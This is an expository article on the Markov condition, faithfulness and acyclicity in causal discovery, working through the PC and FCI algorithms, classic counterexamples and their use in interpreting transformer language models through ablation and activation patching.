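# The Markov condition, faithfulness and acyclicity as assumptions of causal inference in machine learning systems

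## Causal graphs and the parts of a language model they describe

Causal inference is the part of statistics and computer science that tries to establish from data what causes what. Data show dependence, meaning that two quantities rise and fall together or that knowing one helps to predict the other. Several causal explanations usually fit the same dependence. The first quantity may cause the second, some third thing may cause both, or each may affect the other. Choosing among these explanations requires something besides the data, because a larger sample, as Ni (2026) points out in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, only gives us more precise knowledge of a distribution that all of them could have produced.

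Most causal inference methods rely on a short list of assumptions, which often includes the Markov condition, faithfulness and acyclicity. In *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines stated the first two as axioms and built search algorithms on them. Researchers now apply the same reasoning to the internals of language models. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that anyone who says a circuit computes a function, or that one part of a model mediates a behaviour, is making a claim about causal influence, whatever vocabulary they use.

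### Graphs, equations and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from each direct cause to its effect. For example, the graph R → L → C can represent rainfall in the hills (R), the level of a river (L) and the depth of water in a riverside cellar (C). Rainfall is a parent, or direct cause, of the river level, and the river level is a parent of the cellar water. Rainfall affects the cellar only through the river. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that directness depends on which variables the graph includes. If the graph also includes soil moisture between rainfall and the river level, rainfall may no longer be a parent of the river level.

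The graph leaves open how strongly, or in what way, one variable depends on another. A structural causal model fills this in with one equation per variable, giving its value from its parents and an outside (exogenous) input. Measuring each variable as a deviation from its average, suppose that

L = 2R + U

C = 3L + V

Here U is whatever else moves the river, such as snowmelt, and V is whatever else wets the cellar, such as a leaking pipe. Rainfall has no parents in the graph, so an outside input alone determines it. The example also assumes that R, U and V are independent of one another. If snowmelt both raised the river and seeped directly into the cellar, it would be a hidden common cause, an unmeasured variable that causes two or more measured ones. Causal sufficiency is the assumption that there are no hidden common causes.

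An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside. For example, engineers might use a sluice gate to hold the river at 5 units above average, which is written do(L = 5). In the model, L = 5 replaces the equation for L, the other equations stay the same, and the arrow from R into L disappears. The cellar water now averages 15, and rainfall is unaffected.

If R and U each have variance 1, observing the river at 5 is evidence that rainfall is about 2 units above average, but if engineers set the river to 5, its level is no evidence about rainfall. This difference between observing and setting gives the arrows their causal meaning. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, read an arrow X → Y as a prediction that, with every other variable in the graph held fixed, X and Y will vary together if someone forces X to vary, but not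 if someone forces Y to vary.

### Chains, forks, colliders and d-separation

Three variables joined by two arrows can form three patterns. The river example is a chain. Rainfall and cellar water are dependent, but among weeks with the same river level, those with more rain do not have more water in the cellar, so the two are independent given L. In a fork, the middle variable causes the other two. For example, rain raises the river and increases umbrella sales, so umbrella sales predict the river level, but not among days with equal rain.

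A collider has a common effect in the middle, and conditioning on that effect can create dependence between its causes instead of removing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a gas grill, which needs both gas and a press of the igniter to produce a flame. If someone turns the gas knob and presses the igniter at random, gas and igniter are independent. But if there is no flame and the igniter was pressed, the gas is probably off, so the two causes are dependent among cases without a flame. They are also dependent, more weakly, among cases with raw meat, because raw meat is evidence that there was no flame.

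The rule called d-separation extends these patterns to a graph of any size. A path between two variables is any sequence of arrows that joins them, whichever way each arrow points. A set of variables S blocks a path if either of two things holds:

- the path has a chain or fork whose middle variable is in S;
- the path has a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its effects is in S.

If S blocks every path between two variables, S d-separates them.

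In the grill's graph, gas → flame ← igniter with a further arrow flame → meat, the flame d-separates the gas from the meat. The only path between them is gas → flame → meat, and conditioning on the flame blocks it because the flame is the middle of a chain. The flame is also a collider, but only on the path between the gas and the igniter. Whether a variable is a collider therefore depends on the path.

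### What the three assumptions contribute

D-separation is a property of the graph, and the Markov condition connects it to data. Under this condition, a variable is independent, given its parents, of everything that is not its effect, so every d-separation in the graph implies an independence in the data. Faithfulness is the converse, that every independence in the data comes from a d-separation in the graph. Acyclicity means that no variable is a direct or indirect cause of itself.

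The Markov condition lets a researcher infer a causal connection from dependence. If gas and flame stay dependent no matter which other variables one holds fixed, then, given causal sufficiency, the graph must have an arrow between them, since any graph without one implies an independence that the data lack. The condition does not justify leaving an arrow out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the condition by itself never entails that two variables are dependent, and a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables satisfies it whatever the data look like.

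Faithfulness supplies the missing half. With it, an independence in the data counts as evidence that a direct cause is absent, and the graph can become sparse enough to be informative. Acyclicity puts the variables in an order, causes before effects. One can then solve the equations one after another, and the joint probability splits into one factor per variable. For the river this is

P(R, L, C) = P(R) × P(L | R) × P(C | L).

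It also means that some arrows rule out others, which helps when most directions are unknown.

The Markov condition can fail when a variable is too coarse, faithfulness can fail when causal effects cancel, and acyclicity fails when there is feedback. Tench and Demeester (2026), in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, set the standard assumptions aside because they are often violated in practice. Their method pools the output of many algorithms and consults an imperfect expert where the algorithms disagree. It assumes little more than that the algorithms and the expert do better than guessing, so it has no formal guarantees.

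### The PC algorithm

Causal discovery means inferring a causal graph, or a class of graphs, from data. The standard example is the PC algorithm, named after the first initials of Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, who introduced it in 1991. Glymour and colleagues illustrate it on four variables whose graph has the same shape as the grill's. In the grill example, a researcher might have thousands of records of gas, igniter, flame and meat without knowing how grills work. Wind sometimes blows the flame out, and the cook sometimes forgets to put the meat on, so chance affects every step.

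1. Draw an undirected edge between every pair of variables. With four variables there are six edges.
2. Test each pair for independence with nothing held fixed. Gas and igniter pass, so their edge goes, and PC records that the empty set separated them.
3. Test each remaining pair while holding one neighbouring variable fixed. Gas and meat are independent given the flame, and so are igniter and meat. Both edges go, and PC records the flame as the separating variable.
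4. Repeat with two variables held fixed, then three, until no variable has enough neighbours left. Flame and meat remain dependent even given both gas and igniter. Three edges survive, and they all meet at the flame.
5. Orient the colliders. Look at each trio in which two variables share a neighbour but have no edge between them. If the shared neighbour was not in the set that separated the two, both arrows must point into it. The flame played no part in separating gas from igniter, so gas → flame ← igniter.
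6. Propagate. The edge between flame and meat still lacks a direction. An arrow from meat to flame would make the flame a collider between gas and meat, and step 5 would have found it. The arrow must run from flame to meat.

The wind matters in step 4. Without it, gas and igniter would completely determine the flame, so PC would find flame and meat independent given gas and igniter and delete a true edge. This independence would violate faithfulness because gas and igniter don't d-separate flame and meat in the graph.

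*Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* (Colombo and Maathuis, 2012) lists two more propagation rules. In the first, if X → Z → Y is already in place and the edge between X and Y has no direction, PC draws X → Y, because the reverse arrow would create a loop and violate acyclicity. The second covers a four-variable arrangement in which directing an edge the wrong way would create either a loop or a new collider.

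In an acyclic graph, if any set d-separates two variables, then the parents of one of them do. As long as its tests make no mistakes, PC never deletes a true edge, so those parents remain among that variable's neighbours. PC can therefore condition only on sets of neighbours.

### Why the answer is an equivalence class

PC orients every edge in the grill example but none in the river example. Rainfall (R) and cellar water (C) are independent given the river level (L), so PC removes the edge between R and C. Because L separates them, it is not a collider, and PC has no arrowheads to propagate. The output, R – L – C, represents three graphs: the true chain R → L → C, the reversed chain R ← L ← C and the fork R ← L → C.

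No other method using the same independences could do better. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, proved that two acyclic graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same edges, ignoring direction, and the same colliders whose two causes have no edge between them. Graphs that are equivalent to one another form an equivalence class. Graphs with different arrow directions can be equivalent because, by Bayes's rule, P(R) × P(L | R) and P(L) × P(R | L) are the same joint probability.

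Suppose R, U and V are all Gaussian (bell-shaped) with variance 1. In a false model, the river level L comes first, with variance 5, and causes rainfall through R = 0.4L plus noise of variance 0.2, while the cellar equation stays the same. Every variance and covariance matches the true model, so the two models produce identical data. But they predict different effects from seeding the clouds: one extra unit of rain adds 6 units of water to the cellar in the true model and none in the false one. Ni works through the general version of this example and also concludes that the equivalence class determines neither the direction nor the size of the effect.

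This limit applies to inference from conditional independence alone, and other assumptions can overcome it. Ni shows that observational data are enough to identify the arrows if the equations are linear and the outside inputs are independent and non-Gaussian.

Colombo and Maathuis restate the theorem that if the distribution is faithful to an acyclic graph over the measured variables, and every independence judgment is correct, PC returns that graph's equivalence class. The theorem also assumes causal sufficiency. A related algorithm, FCI (Fast Causal Inference), drops that assumption but gives a less definite answer.

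Score-based discovery compares whole candidate graphs by how well they fit the data, with a penalty for complexity. The best-known version, greedy equivalence search, starts with no edges, repeatedly adds the edge that most improves the score, and then removes edges. With unlimited data, Glymour and colleagues expect it to reach the same equivalence class as PC under nearly the same assumptions.

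Because data are finite, researchers use statistical tests in place of perfect knowledge of the independences. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, trace the effects of wrong test results. Missing an independence leaves a spurious edge in the graph, while finding a false one removes a true edge and can also lose the separating set that step 5 relies on, after which the propagation rules spread the error to other arrows.

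The PC algorithm's output can depend on the order of its input variables. Colombo and Maathuis ran PC on the activity of 5,361 genes in 63 yeast samples, using 25 random orderings of the genes. Each run gave roughly 5,000 edges, but only about 1,500 of them appeared under every ordering, and about 2,000 appeared under half the orderings or fewer. The order of the genes has no biological meaning, so a good part of each graph was an artefact.

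The output can still be useful as a guide to experiments. Glymour and colleagues describe a study that ran PC on repeated subsamples of data from 47 plant samples to rank 21,326 genes by their likely effect on flowering time. Five of the top 25 were already known causes. Experimenters could test nine of the others in viable mutant plants, and four of those affected flowering. That is a decent result from so few samples, but the experiments were needed to identify which of the nine had an effect.

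### What a transformer does

A language model takes text and returns a probability for each possible next piece. Most large language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Each position then has its own residual stream, the running sum of vectors that each layer reads from and adds to.

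Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network). Attention heads carry information between positions. For example, a head at the word "it" may bring in information from the earlier noun that "it" refers to. The MLP then transforms the vector at each position separately. The heads and the MLP both add their results to the residual stream, so what a head writes in layer 3 is directly available to every later layer. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

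Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that define these operations, to raise the probability of the token that came next, and repeats this over a very large amount of text. The objective measures only prediction and has no term for causes. After training, the weights stay fixed while the model runs. The numbers the model computes for a particular text are its activations.

Researchers can study what a part of the network does by intervening on it. A component is any part they can intervene on, such as an attention head, a layer or a neuron. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, an average or its value on another input, to see what changes. Activation patching is a controlled version of the last method. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". They then copy one component's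 activation from the second run into the first and check whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. If it does, that component carried some of the information about the country. A circuit is a set of components said to produce a given behaviour.

These are interventions in the same sense as in the sluice gate example, so the difference between observing a value and setting it applies here too. Joshi and colleagues take refusal as their example. An activation may predict whether a model will refuse a request without causing the refusal, because an earlier layer may have shaped both. If a researcher overwrites the activation and refusals change, that is evidence that the activation affects refusal. Joshi and colleagues caution that this evidence covers only the conditions tested and does not show that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal.

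Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward to use as variables in a causal graph. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. These directions are called sparse autoencoder features. Each is rarely active, and some match concepts people can name. Joshi and colleagues point out that training finds a sparse description that reconstructs the activations well, but does not guarantee that it is the only such description or the one the language model uses.

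### Two sets of variables

Causal graphs are used in two ways in the study of language models, and the two are easy to confuse. In the first, the variables are properties of text, such as a document's topic, its author, or whether it contains the word "umbrella", and each document is one observation. Nobody knows the true graph, hidden common causes are widespread, and a researcher with a finished collection of text can only observe it. The researcher must therefore rely on the assumptions to infer causes from the observations, as the yeast geneticist does.

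In the second case, the variables are activations inside the network, and one run of the model on one text is one observation. The program fixes which components can affect which, and a researcher can set any activation to any value and run the model again. This is ideal for some purposes, but it remains open which activations, or combinations of them, make good variables.

A finding about one set is not a finding about the other. Ablation might show that a certain attention head makes "umbrella" more probable after "rain", which is a causal fact about the network. It would not show that rain causes people to carry umbrellas, or even that writing "rain" causes an author to write "umbrella", because those are claims about the world that produced the text.

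### Other meanings of "faithfulness"

Interpretability researchers also use the word "faithfulness" for two other properties, neither of which concerns independence. Circuit faithfulness is how well a proposed circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour. Faithfulness of stated reasoning is whether the steps a model writes out before answering reflect the process that produced the answer. Both need their full names, because either can hold when the causal assumption fails. Suppose two attention heads read the same fact from the prompt and push the output by equal amounts in opposite directions, and nothing else in the network uses that fact. A circuit that omits both heads can match the network's behaviour perfectly, so its circuit faithfulness is high. But the network violates causal faithfulness, because the fact and the output are independent even though two causal routes connect them.

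## What the Markov condition says and when it fails

The Markov condition has three standard forms. The local form is the one about parents: given its parents, a variable is independent of everything that is not its effect. The global form is the one about d-separation: if a set S d-separates two variables, they are independent given S. The third form is a factorisation of the joint probability, with one factor per variable:

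P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ).

The factorisation can greatly reduce how many numbers are needed to specify a joint distribution. For ten yes/no variables, the count falls from 1,023 to at most 35 if no variable has more than two parents.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the three forms of the Markov condition are equivalent when the graph is acyclic. To prove this, one shows that each form implies the next and the last implies the first.

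- **Local to factorisation.** List the variables with causes before effects. Probability theory alone allows us to write the joint probability as a product in which each variable is conditional on everything earlier in the list. The earlier variables include all its parents and none of its effects, so the local form lets us delete everything except the parents.
- **Factorisation to global.** Suppose S d-separates two variables. Keep only those two, the members of S, and the causes of any of these. The factors for all other variables sum to one and drop out. The remaining factors fall into two groups, one for each of the two variables, with nothing in common outside S. A probability that splits in this way makes the two variables independent given S.
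- **Global to local.** A variable's parents d-separate it from its other non-effects. A path that leaves through a parent has that parent in the middle of a chain or fork, so conditioning on the parent blocks it. A path that leaves through an effect has to turn round at a collider before it can reach a non-effect. Since there are no loops, neither that collider nor any of its effects is a parent, so the path is blocked too.

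The last step relies on acyclicity, and graphs with cycles need their own separation rules. For acyclic graphs, Hitchcock (2010) states in *Supplement to Probabilistic Causation* that the Markov condition entails an independence if and only if the graph contains the corresponding d-separation.

### Why independent inputs are enough

In 1991 Pearl and Verma proved that an acyclic structural causal model satisfies the Markov condition if its outside inputs are independent of one another. The equations for the river level and the cellar water, L = 2R + U and C = 3L + V, illustrate the argument.

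1. Substitute the equations into one another until only outside inputs remain. Acyclicity guarantees that this process ends. Here C = 6R + 3U + V.
2. Pick a variable and see where its own input turns up. It can appear only in that variable and its effects. The cellar's input V appears in C but not in R or L.
3. Everything else is therefore a function of the other inputs, and so is independent of this one. V is independent of R and L taken together.
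4. Hold the parents fixed, so that the variable can change only through its own input. With the river at 5, the cellar water is 15 + V. Rainfall carries no information about V, so it carries none about C.

Step 4 gives the local form. The inputs have to be independent jointly, not just in pairs. For example, if two inputs are fair coin tosses and a third records whether the coins match, any two of the inputs are independent but together determine the third. Three variables that each copied one of these inputs would have no arrows between them but would still violate the condition.

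The Markov condition follows from the theorem's premises, so it can fail only if one of them is false. The graph may have a loop, the inputs may be dependent, or a variable may depend on something besides its parents and its own input. The data may also come from a different population than the one the equations describe.

Pearl uses the theorem to judge when a model includes enough variables, which is when the causes left out are independent of one another. Spirtes and colleagues make the stronger claim that well-chosen variables in everyday systems satisfy the condition. They admit that their assumption of independent inputs is partly a convention. If the inputs turn out to be dependent, they conclude that the graph is missing a cause. This makes the condition hard to refute, since a defender can always propose another missing cause.

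### Two words and a hidden topic

Suppose half the documents in a collection are about football, but nobody has recorded which ones. The word "goal" appears in 80% of football documents and 10% of the others, and "referee" appears in 60% and 10%. Within each kind of document, the two words occur independently.

| Documents | P(goal) | P(referee) | Product of the two | P(both words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
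| Football | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Other | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.1575 | 0.245 |

The two words are independent within each kind of document but dependent in the whole collection. The probability of finding both in a document from the whole collection is 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.245, whereas it would be 0.45 × 0.35 = 0.1575 if they were independent. A document with "goal" in it has a 54% chance of containing "referee", compared with 19% for a document without "goal".

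The fork goal ← topic → referee satisfies the Markov condition. A graph with only the two words and no arrow between them violates it, because the topic is a hidden common cause. Adding an arrow from "goal" to "referee" would make the graph fit the data, but it would then falsely imply that if an editor inserted "goal" into every document, the share containing "referee" would rise from 35% to 54% instead of staying at 35%.

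Spirtes and colleagues call a set of variables causally sufficient if it includes every common cause of its members, except those that have the same value for every unit. In the archive of a football magazine, for example, topic can be left out because every article is about football. Spirtes and colleagues do not assert the Markov condition for sets that lack causal sufficiency. A hidden common cause that varies across units therefore shows that the researcher applied the condition to too small a set of variables, but strictly speaking it does not refute the condition.

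We can still draw a weaker conclusion from a dependence between two variables, that either one causes the other or something else causes both. Papineau (2025) treats the step from correlations to causal connections as one of two "bridge principles" on which causal inference depends. In the football example, this step leads to a true conclusion as long as nobody assumes that one word causes the other.

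### Selected samples and mixed populations

Selection can create dependence even when there is no common cause. Among football documents, the words "goal" and "referee" are independent. If a researcher collects these documents by searching for either word, the search finds 92% of them. In this sample, a document without "goal" always contains "referee", while a document with "goal" contains it 60% of the time. Inclusion in the sample is a common effect of the two words, and by unintentionally conditioning on it, the researcher has made them dependent in the sample.

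Mixing populations usually causes trouble by hiding a cause, whereas selection does so by conditioning on an effect. Spirtes and colleagues discuss an example that the statistician Udny Yule published in 1903. Suppose half of all fathers and half of all sons have some attribute, but only 10% of mothers and daughters do, and there is no inheritance in either line. Pooling the two lines equally makes the attribute appear inherited, because 43% of the offspring of parents who have it also have it, compared with 30% of all offspring.

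In this case sex is the missing common cause, and adding it to the graph fixes the problem. Sometimes the missing "common cause" is only membership in a subgroup. Spirtes and colleagues mention patients with Broca's aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain damage. These patients' scores on two cognitive tests might be correlated because the group mixes several kinds of damage, even if no single mental capacity underlies both.

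Variation between units does not always violate the Markov condition. Suppose the coefficients for rain's effect on the river and the river's effect on the cellar both vary from week to week. If they vary independently of each other and of everything else, each is part of its variable's outside input, and the derivation above still holds. The condition fails when something makes both coefficients change together.

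Time can also act as a mixing variable. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that bread prices in England and the sea level in Venice are correlated because both have risen over the centuries. Spirtes and colleagues reply that pooling data from different years mixes different populations. This seems right, but it gives a researcher no way to decide how finely to divide the years.

### Units that influence one another

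Researchers usually treat each record as an independent draw from the same distribution. Suppose forty pupils sit at ten tables of four and answer two true-or-false questions. At each table, one pupil guesses at random and the other three copy. The forty answer sheets contain only ten independent guesses at each question.

Suppose that by chance four of the ten guessers get both questions right, four get both wrong, one gets only the first right, and one gets only the second right. The standard chi-squared statistic for these ten is 3.6, just under the usual threshold of 3.84. For all forty sheets it is 14.4, which looks like strong evidence that the answers are dependent. The Markov condition holds for the process that produces the guesses, but the test gives the wrong result because it counts each guess four times.

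Influence between units can also produce a real dependence that more data won't remove. If one pupil at each of a few tables knows the answers to both questions and whispers them to the others, getting one question right predicts getting the other right. The whisperer is a hidden common cause and also another unit in the same dataset. A graph with separate variables for each pupil could represent this, provided that the pupils don't influence one another in a loop. Treating each table as one unit is simpler, but it leaves only ten observations.

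### Coarse variables and overlapping definitions

A researcher may measure the right common cause too crudely. Suppose that half the documents are about football as before, a quarter are about tennis, and the rest are about politics. The researcher records only whether each document is about sport. Two thirds of the sport documents are about football, so 57% of them contain "goal" and 43% contain "referee". If the words were independent given sport, both would appear in about 25% of the sport documents, but both appear in 32%. The words remain dependent because "goal" is evidence that the sport is football, and the coarse variable doesn't record which sport a document is about.

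The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected to the condition with a similar case from pool. A cue ball hits two other balls, and each may drop into a pocket. Even if we know that there was a collision, seeing one ball drop helps us predict whether the other will. Spirtes and colleagues answer that this description of the collision is too crude, and that the two outcomes would be independent given the cue ball's exact momentum as it struck the others.

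Finer measurement won't fix a failure of the Markov condition caused by variables that overlap by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes three unrelated quantities X, Y and Z, and defines two new variables as X + Y and Y + Z. These are dependent because both include Y, and their correlation is 0.5 if the three quantities have equal variances. No causal process connects the two sums, so a causal graph of them has no arrow to explain the correlation. The researcher has to go back to X, Y and Z, or choose variables that do not share parts.

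### Cartwright's factory

In all the cases so far, better variables or a better sample would restore the condition. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that some causes violate it even when nothing is missing. *Causal Diversity and the Markov Condition* (Cartwright, 1999) popularized the example of a chemical factory whose process succeeds 80% of the time. Every success yields both the intended chemical and a pollutant, and every failure yields neither. The factory is the only common cause, and neither product causes the other. When the factory is running, each product appears with probability 0.8, so the Markov condition requires them to appear together with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, but they actually do so with probability 0.8.

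A structural model could use the same random input for both products. The derivation does not apply to such a model, because it requires a separate, independent input for each product.

A natural reply is that the shared input must represent something, such as whether the reaction started, and that this is the true common cause. Spirtes and colleagues say this about a similar example, a television with an unreliable switch. Even when the switch is on, hearing sound makes a picture more likely. But once we know whether the circuit closed, hearing sound doesn't change the probability of a picture. Most real factories are probably like the television, but Cartwright stipulates that hers has no intermediate step. When the factory runs, it has an 80% chance of producing both things at once, and nothing earlier determines whether it will.

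Quantum physics has a real case like this one. Two particles from one source can have perfectly opposite spins when measured in the same direction, however far apart they are. Experiments that violate Bell's inequality are evidence against any local common cause that would make the results independent. Spirtes and colleagues accept that the condition appears to be false here, unless causes can act instantly at a distance. They reply that classical physics is also false but people still use it to compute orbits, and they ask critics for an everyday system in which the condition fails.

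Hausman and Woodward (1999) offer a more ambitious defence in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*. They argue that the condition is implicit in the idea that causes can be used to manipulate their effects, so nobody can give up one without giving up the other. In outline, their argument is that when the parents of a variable X are held fixed, anything that still changes X comes from outside the graph, much as an intervention would. If another variable Y then changes along with X, we should conclude that X causes Y. So if X does not cause Y, the two must be independent given X's parents.

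This argument needs two assumptions. The first is modularity, which means that one can intervene on each variable without disturbing the mechanisms behind the others. The second is that the leftover variation in X behaves like an intervention on X. The factory is a counterexample to the second, because the pollutant appears when the factory produces the chemical but would not appear if someone poured the chemical into its tank from outside. Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition*, reply that such a case would involve a spontaneous correlation, which violates widely shared expectations about how manipulation works. Cartwright has to assume that such correlations exist, or at least could exist, and that no finer description of the factory would remove them.

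The argument has not held up in its original form. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) acknowledged that Cartwright had exposed gaps in it and set out to reconstruct it. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, still called the proof invalid. Cartwright also objected that its premise is that any relation that passes a certain test is causal, not that causes can be used to manipulate their effects. Steel likewise concluded in *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* that the argument is invalid as stated and supports something weaker than the full condition, though a reformulated version of modularity can make it valid.

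A more practical defence is based on randomised trials. If an experimenter assigns a drug by coin toss, the treatment has no parents among the patients' characteristics. The Markov condition then implies that treatment and recovery are independent unless the drug affects recovery. Spirtes and colleagues argue that without the condition, a correlation between treatment and recovery would need no causal explanation and experiments would be pointless. But a critic can accept the inference in this case without accepting it in every case, because nobody thinks that the coin toss produces recoveries as a by-product.

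*Should Causal Models always be Markovian?* argues that medicine needs causal models that violate the Markov condition, because forks with several causes are widespread there. It also shows that such models are mathematically tractable.

The data alone often cannot settle the dispute. A hidden step in the factory and a truly joint production process would give the same probabilities, and the same results when someone adds or removes either product. A researcher can therefore represent both with the same kind of arrow, which marks dependence without implying that either variable causes the other.

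### Ancestral graphs

The usual symbol for this is a double-headed arrow. In the football example, goal ↔ referee means that neither word causes the other and that something outside the graph connects them. The path rules of d-separation stay almost the same, with the double-headed arrow counting as an arrowhead at both ends.

The global form of the Markov condition also carries over, but the local form and the factorisation can fail if we apply them to the visible parents alone. Suppose the season affects both rainfall and the cellar's leaking pipe, and nobody has recorded the season. The river is still the only parent of the cellar water in the graph, but conditioning on the river no longer makes rainfall and cellar water independent. The global form correctly doesn't imply that they are, because the path R ↔ C stays open when we condition on L.

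An ancestral graph is a compact version of such a graph, designed for inference when some common causes are hidden or the sample is selected. The kind that discovery algorithms use, a maximal ancestral graph, follows two rules:

- Two measured variables have an edge between them if no set of other measured variables makes them independent.
- The end of an edge at X is a plain tail if X causes the other variable, directly or indirectly, or affects which units enter the sample. Otherwise it is an arrowhead.

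An arrow in an ancestral graph therefore means less than an arrow in an ordinary causal graph. In the river example with the hidden season, the edge between rainfall and the cellar becomes R → C. This is correct in that rain eventually wets the cellar, but the arrow doesn't represent a direct effect. An undirected edge, with tails at both ends, arises from selection. For example, the documents the researcher found by searching for either word would give the edge goal — referee.

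This simplification makes a search possible, because a given set of measured variables has only finitely many ancestral graphs, while a causal graph could contain any number of hidden variables. FCI, a relative of the PC algorithm that allows for hidden common causes, searches for a class of these ancestral graphs. It puts a small circle at the end of an edge when the independences do not determine whether that end is a tail or an arrowhead.

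FCI can sometimes establish that a hidden common cause exists. Suppose the football editor asks randomly chosen writers to use the word "goal" and, in a separate random draw, asks writers to use "referee". Requests for "goal" make that word more common but have no association with "referee", and requests for "referee" make that word more common but have no association with "goal". If "goal" caused "referee", requests for "goal" should also have affected "referee", barring an exact cancellation. The same reasoning rules out "referee" causing "goal". The words are still dependent, so FCI draws goal ↔ referee. PC's orientation rules would require arrowheads at both ends of that edge, which an ordinary acyclic graph does not allow.

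More often, allowing for hidden causes weakens the conclusion. In the grill example, we concluded from PC's output that gas and igniter both cause the flame. If hidden common causes are possible, the same independences also fit gas ↔ flame ↔ igniter. The arrowheads at the flame remain, so we can still conclude that the flame causes neither the gas nor the igniter, but we can no longer conclude that either of them causes the flame. Some of this information may be recoverable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that hidden common causes can impose constraints other than independences on the measured variables, and these can rule out graphs that an independence test cannot.

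## What faithfulness says and when it fails

In the football example, FCI ruled out "goal" as a cause of "referee" because requests for "goal" had no association with "referee". That reasoning assumed that nothing exactly cancelled an effect of the requests. Faithfulness is the general form of this assumption. It states that if a set S does not d-separate two variables in the causal graph, the two are dependent given S. Together with the Markov condition, it implies that the independences in the data exactly match the d-separations in the graph. PC relies on this match whenever it deletes an edge because it found an independence.

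Zhang and Spirtes (2008) observe in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* that people who use these methods tend to accept the Markov condition but think faithfulness is more likely to fail.

### Faithfulness and minimality

Minimality is a weaker condition than faithfulness. It requires only that deleting any arrow from the true graph leaves a graph that violates the Markov condition.

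Faithfulness implies minimality. Suppose we could delete the arrow from X to Y and still satisfy the Markov condition. Some set d-separates X and Y in the smaller graph, so X and Y must be independent given that set. But an arrow joins them in the true graph, so no set d-separates them there, and this independence would violate faithfulness.

The converse does not hold, and minimality alone cannot determine the causal order. Zhang and Spirtes point out that for every ordering of the variables, some graph follows that order and satisfies both minimality and the Markov condition. In the grill example, we can order the variables flame, gas, igniter and draw flame → gas, flame → igniter and gas → igniter. Deleting any of these arrows would imply an independence that does not hold in the data, so minimality allows this graph, in which the flame causes the gas to flow. The graph violates faithfulness,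 because gas and igniter are independent in the data but nothing d-separates them in the graph.

*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) distinguishes this condition from a stronger one, P-minimality. Among the graphs that satisfy the Markov condition, P-minimality selects those that imply the most independences. This gives the right graph for the grill but can give a wrong one when causal effects cancel.

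### Two routes that cancel

Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, gives the example of someone who exercises to burn calories and then eats more because of it. Let X be exercise, Z food eaten and Y weight loss, each measured as a deviation from its average, and suppose that

Z = 0.5X + E

Y = 0.6X − 1.2Z + F

where X, E and F are independent and each has variance 1. One extra unit of exercise directly adds 0.6 units of weight loss. It also makes people eat 0.5 units more, which takes away 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

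Y = 0.6X − 1.2(0.5X + E) + F = −1.2E + F.

Exercise has dropped out, so X and Y are independent even though X is a direct cause of Y.

With unlimited data, PC would judge every independence correctly and still return the wrong graph:

1. X and Z have a correlation of 0.45, Z and Y have a correlation of −0.69, and X and Y have a correlation of 0. PC deletes the edge between X and Y and records that the empty set separated them.
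2. X and Y now share the neighbour Z but have no edge between them. Z was not in the set that separated them, so PC orients X → Z ← Y.

This graph omits the true arrow X → Y and reverses the true arrow Z → Y, which implies that losing weight makes people eat less.

Collecting more data would not help. If all the variables are Gaussian, the false model Z = 0.5X − 0.49Y + noise, with noise of variance 0.41, produces exactly the same distribution as the true one. In both models, making everyone exercise more would leave average weight loss unchanged. But cutting food by one unit adds 1.2 units of weight loss in the true model and none in the false one.

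The true graph satisfies minimality here because no independence in the data would let us delete an arrow. But the true graph implies no independences, while the false graph implies one, so P-minimality selects the false graph.

The usual example comes from Hesslow (1976). Contraceptive pills can raise the risk of thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which raises the risk too. If the two effects cancelled exactly, pill use and thrombosis would be independent.

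### Causes that work only in combination

Faithfulness can also fail when each cause has only one route to the effect. Many staircases have a light with two switches. The light is on when the switches are in different positions, a rule called exclusive-or. Suppose that each switch is up or down with equal probability, independently of the other, and that someone recording whether the light is on makes a mistake 10% of the time.

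| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | P(recorded as on) |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 0.1 |
| Up | Down | 0.9 |
| Down | Up | 0.9 |
| Down | Down | 0.1 |

If we know only that switch 1 is up, the probability of "on" is the average of 0.1 and 0.9, which is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if switch 1 is down. Each switch alone is therefore independent of the record, although the two together predict it with 90% accuracy.

PC finds that all three pairs are independent, deletes every edge on its first pass and returns three unconnected variables. This graph violates the Markov condition, because switch 1 predicts the record once we know the position of switch 2. A further test could therefore detect an error but not identify the correct graph. Marx and colleagues show that in such a trio any one of the variables could be the common effect of the other two.

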